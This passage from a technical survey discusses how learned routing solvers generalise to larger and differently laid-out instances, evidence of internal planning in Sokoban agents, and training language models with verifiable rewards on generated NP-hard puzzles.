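Library instances are both larger than the training maps and laid out differently. Ba and colleagues also report results on uniform maps, which differ from the training maps only in size. L2R's gap was 4.5% with 1,000 cities and 4.8% with 10,000, about half its gaps on library instances of similar size. DRHG's gaps were 0.4% and 1.8%, compared with 1.5% and 4.5% on the library instances. The comparison is rough because the library groups cover a range of sizes, but layout seems to matter at least as much as size for these two solvers. LEHD's gap rose from 0.6% with 100 uniform cities to 3.1% with 1,000, so size alone also hurt its performance.

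Layout also matters at a fixed size, as POMO's results on clusters in the MixRoute tests showed. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with more layouts in *Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts*. Their POMO, trained on uniform 100-city maps, had a gap of 2.16% on clustered maps but only 0.2% to 0.7% on four other layouts it hadn't seen, so a new layout isn't always hard.

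In vehicle routing, vehicle capacity matters too. If demands are whole numbers from 1 to 9, a vehicle with a capacity of 20 serves about four customers per trip, and one with a capacity of 250 serves about 50. The network receives each demand as a fraction of the capacity, so the average input is 0.25 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Yi and colleagues tested POMO at five capacities, always with 100 customers. Its plans were 0.9% shorter than those from a brief run of LKH-3 under the training conditions, but 8.3% longer on average when the capacity varied.

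Berto and colleagues trained POMO on vehicle routing with 50 customers and tested it on several sets from CVRPLib. The gap was 3.13% on set A, whose instances have 31 to 79 customers, and 16.80% on set X, which goes up to 1,000. Size doesn't explain all of the difference. The gap was 13.52% on set F, which has just three instances, based on real deliveries to between 44 and 134 customers.

They also trained one version on several layouts and another on several kinds of routing problem. The first did slightly better on set A, with a gap of 2.97%, but much worse on set X, at 23.69%. Varying the layout at 50 customers evidently doesn't help a network generalise to larger sizes. They conclude that training on several problems greatly improves generalisation, but this holds only for some sets. The gap fell from 6.72% to 3.72% on set P, but only from 16.80% to 16.69% on set X. POMO dates from 2020,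 and newer policies do much better. ReLD, for example, reached 4.10% on 99 instances from set X.

### Why gaps grow with size

If n cities lie at random in a square with sides of length 1, the distance from a city to its nearest neighbour is typically about 1/(2√n). This is 0.05 for 100 cities and 0.005 for 10,000. A network trained on 100-city maps has seldom had to distinguish between cities 0.005 apart, but on the larger map the choice of the next city depends on such small differences.

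Attention, the weighted average that updates each city's vector, also spreads over more cities. Suppose that training on 100-city maps has produced a layer that scores every city within a distance of 0.18 four points higher than the rest. About 10 of the 100 cities lie that close. Since e⁴ is about 55, they receive

10 × 55 / (10 × 55 + 90) = 86%

of the weight. On a 10,000-city map, about 1,000 cities lie within the same distance. They still receive 86% between them, but the ten nearest, which usually include the best next stop, receive less than 1%.

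*Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* measures this effect in networks trained on 100 cities. On new 100-city maps, a plain transformer gave nearby cities more weight than distant ones. This preference disappeared on 1,000-city maps, but it persisted in a modified transformer whose attention weights depend on information gathered from each city's nearest neighbours. Losing the preference harmed the solver less than one might expect. After further training on 500-city maps, the solver had a gap of 0.33% with the modified network and 0.52% with the plain one, though the extra training may have restored some of the preference.

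Improvement policies also fail because the value of a 2-opt move depends on the tour as well as on the two cities chosen. The move removes the link from each of those cities to the next one in the tour. Irazusta Garmendia (2026), in *A First Guess Is Rarely the Final Answer*, gives an example with six cities on a line, at −1, 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11. In one tour, 10 follows 0 and 11 follows 1, and the move that cuts the links from 0 and 1 shortens the tour by 18. In another tour, −1 follows 0 and 2 follows 1, and the move on the same two cities lengthens the tour by 2.

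Many improvement policies label each city with its position in the tour, expressed as an angle on a circle, and the network has to use these angles to find each city's successor. The next stop is 3.6 degrees further round in a tour of 100 cities, but 0.36 degrees in a tour of 1,000. A network that has learned to find the successor 3.6 degrees ahead will therefore find the city ten stops later in the larger tour.

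A 1,000-city tour also has about a hundred times as many possible 2-opt moves as a 100-city tour, and the best ones shorten the tour by less. Rough estimates of these gains that were good enough at 100 cities may no longer separate helpful moves from harmful ones.

Irazusta Garmendia tested three published improvement policies, including DACT and NeuOpt, all trained on 100 cities. At that size, all three beat greedy 2-opt, a method without learning that repeatedly makes the best available move until none helps. From 500 cities on, all three did worse than greedy 2-opt.

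### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to let the policy choose only among nearby cities. INViT, for example, uses the 35, 50 and 65 nearest cities and rescales their coordinates to resemble those seen in training, so a 10,000-city map looks much like a small one at every step. L2R, DRHG and an iterated version of SIL were the only learned solvers to finish all 338 of the survey's instances, and Ba and colleagues attribute this to search restrictions of this kind. The restriction assumes that the next stop is usually close, which holds for problems about distance but may not hold for others. It can also produce tours that are good locally but poor overall, because the policy ignores cities beyond its neighbourhood. This may partly explain L2R's gap of 8 to 9% on large instances.

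A second approach splits a large problem into small ones. GLOP uses one learned model to divide the customers among vehicles and a second solver to plan each vehicle's route. Berto and colleagues compare it with the attention model applied to the whole instance. The table gives the average total distance and, for the largest size, the time per instance in seconds.

| Method | 1,000 customers | 2,000 customers | 7,000 customers | Time at 7,000 |
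|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model alone | 61.4 | 114.4 | 354.3 | 26 |
| GLOP with attention model | 46.9 | 64.7 | 190.9 | 2.0 |
| GLOP with LKH-3 | 45.5 | 62.8 | 190.1 | 3.9 |
| LKH-3 alone | 46.4 | 64.9 | 245.0 | 501 |

At 7,000 customers, the attention model's plans were 86% longer than the best in the table when it worked alone, and 0.4% longer when the problem was split so that it planned one vehicle at a time. LKH-3 also did badly on the whole problem at that size, so beating it there is not a strong result. The drawback of splitting is that a customer assigned to the wrong vehicle stays there unless the program divides the problem again. H-TSP, which splits a TSP in a similar way, took about 21 seconds on the survey's largest instances, with a gap of 12.3% on the 40 it solved. It also failed on 33 of the 69 small instances.

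Heavier decoders such as those of BQ and LEHD, which reprocess the remaining cities at every step, do well on small library instances, with gaps of about 5%, smaller than L2R's. On large instances they are slow or run out of memory. LEHD averaged 1,386 seconds on the 11 large instances it solved, nine times L2R's average over all 50, and BQ solved only four. On the middle group, both had larger gaps than random insertion, so better information about the remaining cities doesn't make up for training on small uniform maps.

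To address distribution shift directly, Miao and colleagues trained a policy on uniform maps, clustered maps and mixtures of the two, drawing more training maps from the kinds it handled worst. Their network contains eight small subnetworks, called experts, and its decoder picks three of them based on the map's layout. They tested it on 20 instances from TSPLIB and 20 from CVRPLib, all with 100 to 200 locations, close to the training size of 100.

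| Policy | Training layouts | TSPLIB gap | CVRPLib gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | Uniform | 2.38% | 5.55% |
| AMDKD | Several | 0.96% | 3.93% |
| Experts | Several | 0.61% | 3.80% |

AMDKD already achieved most of the improvement without experts. The experts roughly double the solving time, from 5.1 to 9.6 seconds for 1,000 TSP maps. Identifying the layouts on which the model does poorly also requires LKH-3 solutions for 3,000 validation maps, so training still depends partly on a solver.

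MixRoute, from Yi and colleagues, keeps the uniform training maps but changes how the network rescales its internal numbers. POMO rescales them using the average and spread over the cities of one map. MixRoute combines this with two other rescalings, learning how to weight the three for each city. It takes about as long as POMO to run and, across seven CVRPLib sets with 15 to 1,000 locations, reduced the average gap from 11.80% to 7.94%. It did worse than POMO when the width of customers' time windows changed, with a gap of 12.55% compared with 7.73%.

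Learned local search can transfer to larger maps if the network's inputs don't depend on size. In NICO, Irazusta Garmendia represents a tour by its links, so the two links that a 2-opt move removes contain all four cities that matter. The network doesn't receive absolute coordinates, and the program adds each move's exact gain to the network's score for that move, so the network only has to learn when to depart from the greedy choice. After training on at most 100 cities, first by imitating a search two moves deep and then by reinforcement learning, NICO had a gap of 1.1% on 1,000-city maps. The gap was 10.7% for greedy 2-opt and 36% for the best earlier learned policy.

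Removing the size-dependent inputs helped only when the program also supplied the exact gains, so part of NICO's success comes from a formula that the model did not learn. The program must calculate a gain for every possible move at every step, and this computation grows with the square of the number of cities. Hand-written search can account for even more of a result. GFACS, a system in the survey that combines learned link scores with local search, had a gap of 2.38% on the 152 TSP instances it solved. When Ba and colleagues switched off the local search in the last round, it solved 88, with a gap of 45.42%.

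The remaining option is to train the network further at the target size. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* does this with its solver, ResizeCO. On 500-city maps, the solver's gap was 0.33% with reinforcement learning at that size and 2.71% without it. Skipping the small maps and starting at 500 cities gave a gap of 2.29%, so both stages matter. This approach requires a new training run for each target size.

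This corrects for size much better than for layout. ResizeCO had a gap of 2.05% when moved from 1,000 to 10,000 uniform cities. On vehicle routing, its plans were 0.1% shorter than the reference, which came from running HGS on instances much larger than it was built for. The gap was 5.40% on TSPLIB maps of about 12,000 to 14,000 cities and 8.64% on CVRPLib instances with 7,000 to 15,000 customers.

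## Planning ahead in trained agents

A tour of 10,000 cities takes 100 times as many decisions as a tour of 100, but a policy that copes with the larger map does not necessarily plan further ahead, because a long task may need no foresight. In a straight Sokoban corridor with one box and a target at the far end, a kind of level that researchers have given to language models, the keeper only has to keep pushing, whether the corridor is 5 squares long or 50. A short task can still need foresight, as in the 3×3 room from the first section, which takes two moves to solve but which a careless player can lose in the same number.

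### Long tasks and tasks that need planning

The difficulty of planning ahead depends on the number of decisions, how many choices the agent has at each one, how long a mistake takes to show, and whether the agent can repair it.

| Problem | Decisions | Choices each time | When a mistake shows | Can the agent repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 50 cities | 49 | 49 at first, then fewer | Sometimes not until the last hop | No, but it can always finish a tour |
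| Rubik's Cube | At most 20 with perfect play | 18 | Only when the solution turns out long | Yes, by reversing the turn |
| Sudoku, 50 blanks, no erasing | 50 | Up to 9 | When no digit fits some blank | No, and the puzzle is lost |
| Sokoban, four boxes | Dozens | Up to 4 | Often long after the push | Sometimes, and otherwise the level is lost |

A routing problem with more cities requires more decisions and offers more choices, but a mistake still only makes the tour longer. In Sokoban, extra boxes hardly change the number of moves available at each step, but they give each push more ways to make the level unsolvable.

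Even in the TSP, a mistake can take a long time to show. Suppose four cities lie on a line at 0, 1, −2 and 6, and the salesman starts at 0. If he always goes to the nearest unvisited city, he visits 1, then −2, then 6, and returns to 0, a total of 1 + 3 + 8 + 6 = 18. The shortest tour is 16, because every tour has to cover the distance of 8 between −2 and 6 twice. His mistake is the second move, from 1 to −2, which is 3 away, instead of to 6, which is 5 away. After the first move he could still have completed a shortest tour, 0, 1, 6, −2, 0.

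| Distance so far | Nearest city first | Shortest tour |
|---|---|---|
| After hop 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After hop 2 | 4 | 6 |
| After hop 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Back home | 18 | 16 |

In this travelling salesman example, the wrong route looks shorter until the last hop. Two hops from city 1, the wrong route has length 11 and the right one 13, so the agent must also count the return to the starting city to choose correctly. The mistake makes the tour only 12.5% longer than the optimal one, and an improvement policy could fix it with one 2-opt move.

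### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a measure of how much lookahead a task needs. It comes from a simple algorithm. To choose an action, the algorithm tries every sequence of the next k actions, plays m episodes to the end with random moves after each one, and averages the returns. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the procedure from the next state. With A actions per step and T steps, this takes about T² × A^k × m steps of play, which equals T² × A^H if

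H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

On the line, k = 1 and m = 1 are enough. Every first hop can still lead to a tour of 16, and after the second choice only one city remains, so a single random completion gives the exact length of the rest of the tour. The effective horizon is therefore 1, the lowest possible value, although a salesman who adds up distances has to look three hops ahead. The random completions include the trip home, which the nearest-city rule leaves out. They would work less well on larger maps because they favour cities that are close to the salesman and far from the other unvisited ones. This preference gives the shortest tour on the line, but it won't generally do so with 50 scattered cities.

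The 4×4 Sudoku with eight blanks is at the other extreme. Suppose the agent fills the blanks in a fixed order, can't erase, and gets a reward only for a correct grid. After a correct first digit, random play solves the rest on average once in 4⁷ = 16,384 tries, so the algorithm needs thousands of episodes to tell the right digit from the wrong ones. The effective horizon is about 8, the length of the episode. A person needs no lookahead to fill the first blank, because only one digit fits. The effective horizon measures how hard the task is to learn from its rewards by trial and error, which is not quite the same as how much planning the task requires.

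Laidlaw and colleagues show that a delayed reward need not be a problem. In one of their examples, every correct action earns 1, and the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the episode. The effective horizon stays the same if the agent receives all the rewards at the end, because random episodes with more correct actions still earn higher totals. When only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode.

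"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" tested the effective horizon on 155 environments in which a program could list every state. These were 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 gridworlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, an agent could play optimally by always taking the action with the best average result under random play. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. The paper also compared formulas for ranking the environments by how long PPO would need. A formula based only on episode length and the number of actions had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the true order, while one based on the effective horizon had 0.81. This is good evidence that episode length is a poor guide to difficulty, at least in games of this kind.

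The measure is harder to apply to the problems in the earlier sections. None of the 155 environments is a routing or packing problem, and each has a single fixed starting state, so an agent can succeed by learning one sequence of actions. A routing policy has to solve maps it has never seen, and Laidlaw and colleagues say that their measure does not capture generalisation. The measure also counts only an exactly optimal policy as success, while a tour 1% longer than the shortest is usually good enough. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extended the idea to environments with chance events. It fits a model to the results of random play, so that information from one state can carry over to similar ones.

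### What a routing policy computes before its first move

A constructive policy outputs one city at a time, but it may have done much of the planning already. According to *Rethinking Light Decoder-based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025), the attention model and POMO have light decoders, so the encoder must store everything any later step might need in one fixed vector per city before the first choice, which may dilute the information that matters at a particular step.

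Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, looked for signs of planning in these vectors with probes, which are simple models, usually linear, trained to predict some fact from the numbers inside a network. They trained a probe to distinguish links in the optimal tour from links to a nearby city that are not in it. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random optimal link above a random link of the other kind, so guessing gives 0.5. Distances alone scored about 0.5, as did the vectors before the first attention layer. The vectors after the encoder scored 0.76 for both the attention model and POMO, so the encoder does more than record which cities are close. When the probe could also use products of the numbers, the scores rose to 0.83 and 0.86 respectively.

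*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025) describes some of this extra information. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split a network's internal numbers into features that people can interpret. Some features respond to cities on the outer boundary of the map, some to dense clusters, and some to lines that divide the map into regions. The boundary is useful because the shortest tour always visits the outermost cities in their order around the edge.

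Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, found that the attention model and POMO mostly build routes in a fixed pattern. From the starting city, the attention model sweeps anticlockwise round the map and POMO sweeps clockwise, both swinging between the outer and inner cities as they go. When Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered maps, it swept through each cluster this way before moving to the next. A fixed sweep is a sensible strategy for scattered cities, but it needs little planning for the particular map.

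Askari and colleagues trained probes on three networks to predict which city each network would visit several steps later. The probes predicted the next city almost perfectly for all three. Two steps ahead, the probe for LEHD, which has a heavier decoder than the other two, was still right about 80% of the time, while accuracy fell sharply for the others. The LEHD probe stayed more accurate up to four or five steps ahead.

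The researchers then tested whether LEHD uses this information. They took the second most likely next city, worked out the route that would follow it, and strengthened the signal for cities two to five steps along that route, without changing the signal for either candidate for the next step. LEHD's preference shifted towards the second candidate. Random changes of the same size, and changes to cities much further along the route, did not cause this shift.

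LEHD also accounts for the return to the starting city. When Askari and colleagues replaced the network's internal representation of that city with that of a city in roughly the opposite direction, LEHD tended to visit the remaining cities in reverse order, finishing near the substitute. POMO's order hardly changed.

This is the best evidence so far that a routing network looks ahead, but it doesn't show where the ability comes from. LEHD was trained on solved tours by supervised learning, and the other two by reinforcement learning, so either the training or the heavier decoder could explain the difference. Askari and colleagues say that lookahead explains why LEHD generalises well to larger maps. In the tests by Ba and colleagues, however, LEHD did worse than the nearest-neighbour rule on the largest TSP instances, so looking four or five cities ahead was not enough there.

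### Training a policy to predict several cities

Askari and colleagues suggest training LEHD to predict several cities at once, a few months after *Learning with Foresight* tried something similar. LEHD's usual training predicts only the next city. Their method adds four small modules that predict the four cities after that, and the training loss is the usual error plus the modules' average error, weighted by 0.2 on the TSP. They remove the modules after training, so the finished policy runs as fast as before. The training data were one million 100-city tours solved by Concorde. The table gives optimality gaps for single greedy tours.

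| Test maps | LEHD | LEHD with lookahead training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 uniform cities | 0.56% | 0.53% |
| 500 uniform cities | 1.75% | 1.71% |
| 1,000 uniform cities | 3.56% | 2.85% |
| TSPLIB, 200 to 500 cities | 4.37% | 2.41% |
| TSPLIB, 500 to 1,000 cities | 8.73% | 15.60% |
| TSPLIB, all sizes | 6.84% | 6.40% |

The gain on uniform maps is tiny up to 500 cities and substantial at 1,000, as expected if short-sighted choices add up over a long tour. The TSPLIB results are mixed. The gap nearly doubled on its maps of 500 to 1,000 cities, but it has few maps of this size, so a couple of bad tours may explain the increase.

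It is also doubtful that the modules learn to look far ahead. Each one receives the correct city for the step before the one it predicts. The fourth module, for example, gets the salesman's true position after four more stops and only has to choose the next stop, which is easier than predicting five stops ahead from the present position. The extra predictions may help simply because they give the network a more varied training signal on each tour, and the paper lists this kind of regularisation among the benefits. The method is supervised, and the paper leaves reinforcement learning with the same modules to future work.

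### A Sokoban agent without a model of the game

Sokoban gives clearer evidence about planning, because an agent that doesn't look ahead loses levels. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent by reinforcement learning without a model of the game to simulate moves with. Their network, the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), stores a set of numbers for each square of the level and updates them from the neighbouring squares. The version that most later studies use has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

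After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of new Sokoban levels with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. I2A, an older agent that simulates future moves with a learned model, solved 84% in the same tests. The DRC remains the standard agent for research on learned planning in Sokoban, and later teams have studied its internal workings.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. In their view, an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time to think. The DRC did all three to some extent. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. To give it extra time to think, they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while its network kept running. This raised its success rate by about 5% on medium levels, which they had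 selected because a weaker network failed them. A simpler network with memory did not improve with the extra steps.

These results are what one would expect from an agent that plans, but an agent that had learned many good rules of thumb might also produce them. Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them in 10 hours, while a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

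### Reading and changing the agent's plan

Looking for plans inside a network required stricter definitions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network "causally represents" a plan if a simple model can decode the plan from the network's internal state, and if changing that state changes the actions to match. Search is a stronger condition that requires generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. An agent can therefore have a plan without having searched for it, like a commuter who takes the usual route to work.

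They trained their own DRC and built probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would move from it. The probe for box moves was right more than 90% of the time even 50 steps in advance, so by their definition the network holds a plan. They also altered the network's internal numbers so that the probe gave a different direction, and the agent pushed the box that way in 49.3% of cases on average. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously jamming a box. Many of the failures therefore seem to be changes that would have pushed a box somewhere useless. Altering the keeper's route in the same way worked in only 7.1% of cases on average, so the plan is mainly about the boxes.

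The plan also improves over the first few steps, getting longer and predicting the agent's later moves better. Six extra thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. Some levels were solved only with these extra steps. Without them, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels, which suggests that it took an easy reward before its plan for the other boxes was ready.

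The agent sometimes gains extra time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such circles in the medium levels, most of them starting within the first five moves. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When they trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, the agents replaced many of the circles with standing still. A six-move circle reduces the reward by 0.6 and finishing a level earns 10, so the circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 6 percentage points.

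Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares alternative plans. They looked for a number that represents the value of each plan and couldn't find one. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also unrelated to the number of positions an ordinary A* search explores on it. Their low confidence in this conclusion is justified, because the network might store such values in a form their probes couldn't read, or search in a way that doesn't resemble A*.

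Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same kind of agent at about the same time and concluded that it does plan, using a form of search. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To test whether plans influenced actions, they made 200 levels by hand with a short and a long path for the keeper, and 200 with the same choice for one box. They then altered the network to favour the long path. The keeper took it in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they altered, and the box in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size worked in 4% to 34%. They also found that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when its plans became readable.

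The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mostly of examples in which the network seems to start on an obvious route for a box, reach an obstacle and switch to a longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw such revisions. The two groups disagree partly because they define their terms differently. Bush and colleagues count dropping a route that turns out to be blocked as evaluation, but Taufeeque and colleagues would call it search only if the network had several plans and picked the one with the highest value.

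### How the network builds the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the keeper will leave that square in a particular direction. For example, if a box has to go two squares down and then two to the right, a "down" channel is active on its first two squares and a "right" channel on the next two.

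The network builds such a path in several steps:

1. It marks the squares next to the boxes, the targets and the keeper.
2. At each update it extends the marks by one square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Continuing straight gets more weight than turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few squares, which lets a different path grow.
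4. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This account supports Bush and colleagues' description of a search from both ends, including a simple form of backtracking, though it doesn't include a step in which the network predicts how well two complete plans would turn out and compares them. The competition between paths is a kind of choice, but it depends on the strength of their signals.

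Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels matter by erasing the memory in them at each step, which cut the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. Directly changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% with the earlier probes. They found similar structures in four other networks they had trained separately.

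Failing a longer level doesn't prove that an agent can't look ahead, since its plan may just be too long to store. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's fixed-size output layer so that it could play on larger grids, then tested it on zigzag levels, which are long but involve no difficult choices. The agent solved them on every grid up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 on, however many thinking steps it had. In 2025, they multiplied the weights that extend the paths by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40×40 level without further training. The agent apparently fails such levels when the path is too long for its memory to hold, because the signal fades with distance.

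### Breaking a long task into shorter ones

Long horizons also make training harder. According to *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), the best action depends on the state and goal in a more complicated way as the goal gets further away, which is harder for a network to learn even if the agent knows the exact value of every action. According to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), a distant goal also carries little information about the next action, so the network learns to rely on irrelevant details of the current state instead. One remedy is a hierarchy, in which one policy chooses a nearby subgoal and another works out how to reach it.

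Pastukhov (2025), in *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks*, built a six-level hierarchy of policies. The lowest policy outputs a short run of moves. Each higher policy takes a starting position and a goal, predicts a landmark position roughly halfway between them, and has the policy below it plan the way there. A simulator then plays these moves, and the lower policy plans the second half from where the keeper and boxes end up. Each higher level doubles the length of the plan, so one call at the top produces 31 landmarks and 32 short runs of moves.

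During training, the program tries 100 random intermediate goals for each problem, keeps the plan that ends closest to the target position, and trains all the policies on the best plans. Because plans are scored by their distance from the target, the agent gets useful feedback long before it solves a level. This process produces the intermediate goals without human examples.

With a single call, the top policy solved 13% of new levels, and its solutions averaged 65 moves. One difficulty is that the keeper's final position isn't known in advance. When the program tried every possible final position, it solved 46%. With 36,000 calls per level it solved more than 90%, but these solutions averaged 215 moves. By comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues put the median solution on the standard training levels at 30. Guez and colleagues stopped each attempt after 120 moves, so many of these solutions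 would have failed in their tests. The 13% result is more interesting as evidence of planning, because the policies lay out a whole solution through landmarks without trying alternatives. The method is well behind the DRC at solving Sokoban, and the DRC needs no simulator.

Working backwards from the goal can also shorten a task. Shoham and Elidan (2021), in *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning*, first trained an agent that starts from the finished level and pulls the boxes away from their targets. They then trained a second agent to play forwards, using hints from the first agent's results, such as how far the current position is from the one where the first agent ended up. They didn't want the second agent just to copy the first in reverse, because the start of a level can require the opposite of what works near the end. In one of their examples, the player first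 has to push boxes away from the targets to clear a path, so a rule of always bringing boxes closer to their targets fails at once.

With the hints and a search at test time, the program solved 88 of the 90 levels in XSokoban, a set of difficult levels designed by people, after training on only 155 beginner levels. Without the backward agent, it solved 60. The result matters mainly for what it shows about learning, since FESS, a hand-written program, had already solved all 90 in 2020. The backward agent's task was much easier than solving a level because it could leave the boxes anywhere, but its hints about how the level ends still enabled the forward agent to solve 28 more.

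## Training language models on generated problems

The Sokoban agents in the last section see a new position after every move. A language model can work on the same kind of problem without that feedback, by reading a description of the instance and writing out its reasoning and an answer. A program then scores the answer. Researchers call training on this score reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has become a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming. Good problems in those subjects are limited in number and expensive to collect, so some researchers use puzzle generators instead. The main claim for these generators is that training on their puzzles also makes a model better at other tasks.

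### From a prompt to a score

In RLVR, each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. The verifier, the program that checks a proposed solution and returns a score, runs once at the end. In the travelling salesman problem, a Jumanji environment tracks the visited cities and masks them so that the agent can't choose them again. A language model has to track them itself and can name a city twice. But it can also reject a tour in its reasoning and try another before it answers, so an early mistake does less harm than a bad push does in Sokoban.

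*NP-ENGINE* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a training system from ten NP-hard tasks in five domains. Forge, the 2026 paper from the first section, is a later version of the same work, which Li and colleagues also published as OPT-BENCH. (A different benchmark called *OPT-BENCH* (2026) tests agents that revise their solutions over many rounds, on 20 machine-learning tasks and 10 NP-hard ones.) For one task in each NP-ENGINE domain, the last column of the table gives an answer that obeys the rules and takes little or no effort to produce.

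| Domain | Tasks | An easy valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Graph clustering | Largest set of points that are all linked; largest set with no links; colouring with the fewest colours | A different colour for every point |
| Scheduling | Fitting meetings into rooms and times | Schedule one meeting |
| Partitioning | Splitting a network into equal halves with the least weight of links between them | Any equal split |
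| Subset selection | Knapsack; covering a set with the fewest subsets; reaching a target sum with as many numbers as possible | Pack one light item |
| Path planning | TSP; longest round trip along the links of a network | Visit the cities in the order listed |

Each task has three parts. A generator produces instances, usually by hiding a known solution inside a larger random problem. A verifier checks that a solution follows the rules and measures its quality. A heuristic supplies a good solution for comparison. For the TSP, the heuristic builds tours from several starting points by repeatedly going to the nearest unvisited city, then makes 2-opt moves until none shortens the tour. The designers chose problem sizes by testing a model without special training, aiming for success rates of 70–90% on easy instances and 10–40% on hard ones. For the TSP, easy means 10 to 20 cities and hard means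 35 to 45.

One of the paper's TSP examples has four cities, numbered 0 to 3. The prompt lists the distances, which are 10 between cities 0 and 1, 15 between 0 and 2, 20 between 0 and 3, 35 between 1 and 2, 25 between 1 and 3, and 30 between 2 and 3. It asks for the shortest tour as a list of cities. The reward is

R = format + quality,

where format is +1 if the answer follows the required layout and −1 if not, and quality is the heuristic's tour length divided by the model's. An invalid tour gets −1.5 instead of a quality score. The table scores three answers in the correct layout, and adds a right-or-wrong reward and the reward that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NPG-Muse*, used for a similar purpose.

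| Answer | Length | Right or wrong | NP-Engine | NPG-Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 0 | Invalid, skips city 2 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 | 95 | 0 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 | 80 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The verifier has to check validity before length, because the tour that skips city 2 is only 55 long and would otherwise get a quality score of 80/55, or 1.45. Valid answers can also score above 1 if they beat the heuristic. This seems to have happened in the scheduling tests, where one model's answers were valid 97.0% of the time and had an average quality of 97.5%.

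The usual training method is GRPO, introduced in the section on routing. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting signal determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that answer. Suppose a group of four answers contains the best tour, two tours of length 95 and an invalid tour. Under NP-Engine's reward, the signals are +0.68, +0.53, +0.53 and −1.73, so the model learns mainly to avoid invalid tours. If the fourth answer is also a valid tour of length 95, the best tour gets +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so the model learns to prefer short tours. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the best tour gets +1.73 and the others −0.58 each in both cases, so the model never learns that a valid tour is better than an invalid one.

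### Right-or-wrong and graded rewards

Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family that newer ones have since overtaken. After 15,000 generated problems, its share of valid answers rose from 29.6% to 93.1%, and its average quality, counting invalid answers as 0, rose from 14.6% to 46.6%. In the paper's abstract, the 29.6% and 14.6% are listed as GPT-4o's scores, but they are Qwen2.5's scores before this training. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model without this training, had a slightly lower share of valid answers (91.5%) but a much higher average quality (76.9%).

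Dividing average quality by the share of valid answers gives the quality of the valid answers alone.

| Domain | Valid answers, before → after | Quality of valid answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Graph clustering | 11.0% → 89.7% | 28% → 31% |
| Scheduling | 40.0% → 85.0% | 50% → 51% |
| Partitioning | 67.0% → 99.0% | 51% → 54% |
| Subset selection | 26.7% → 93.7% | 57% → 84% |
| Path planning | 3.5% → 98.2% | 29% → 29% |

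Outside subset selection, the model learned to obey the rules but improved little at optimising. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained model's few valid answers may have come from easier instances. But a quality of 29% in path planning means the tours are typically more than three times as long as the heuristic's. In partitioning, GPT-4o, o3 and most other models also score about 50%, which suggests that almost any equal split would get about that score.

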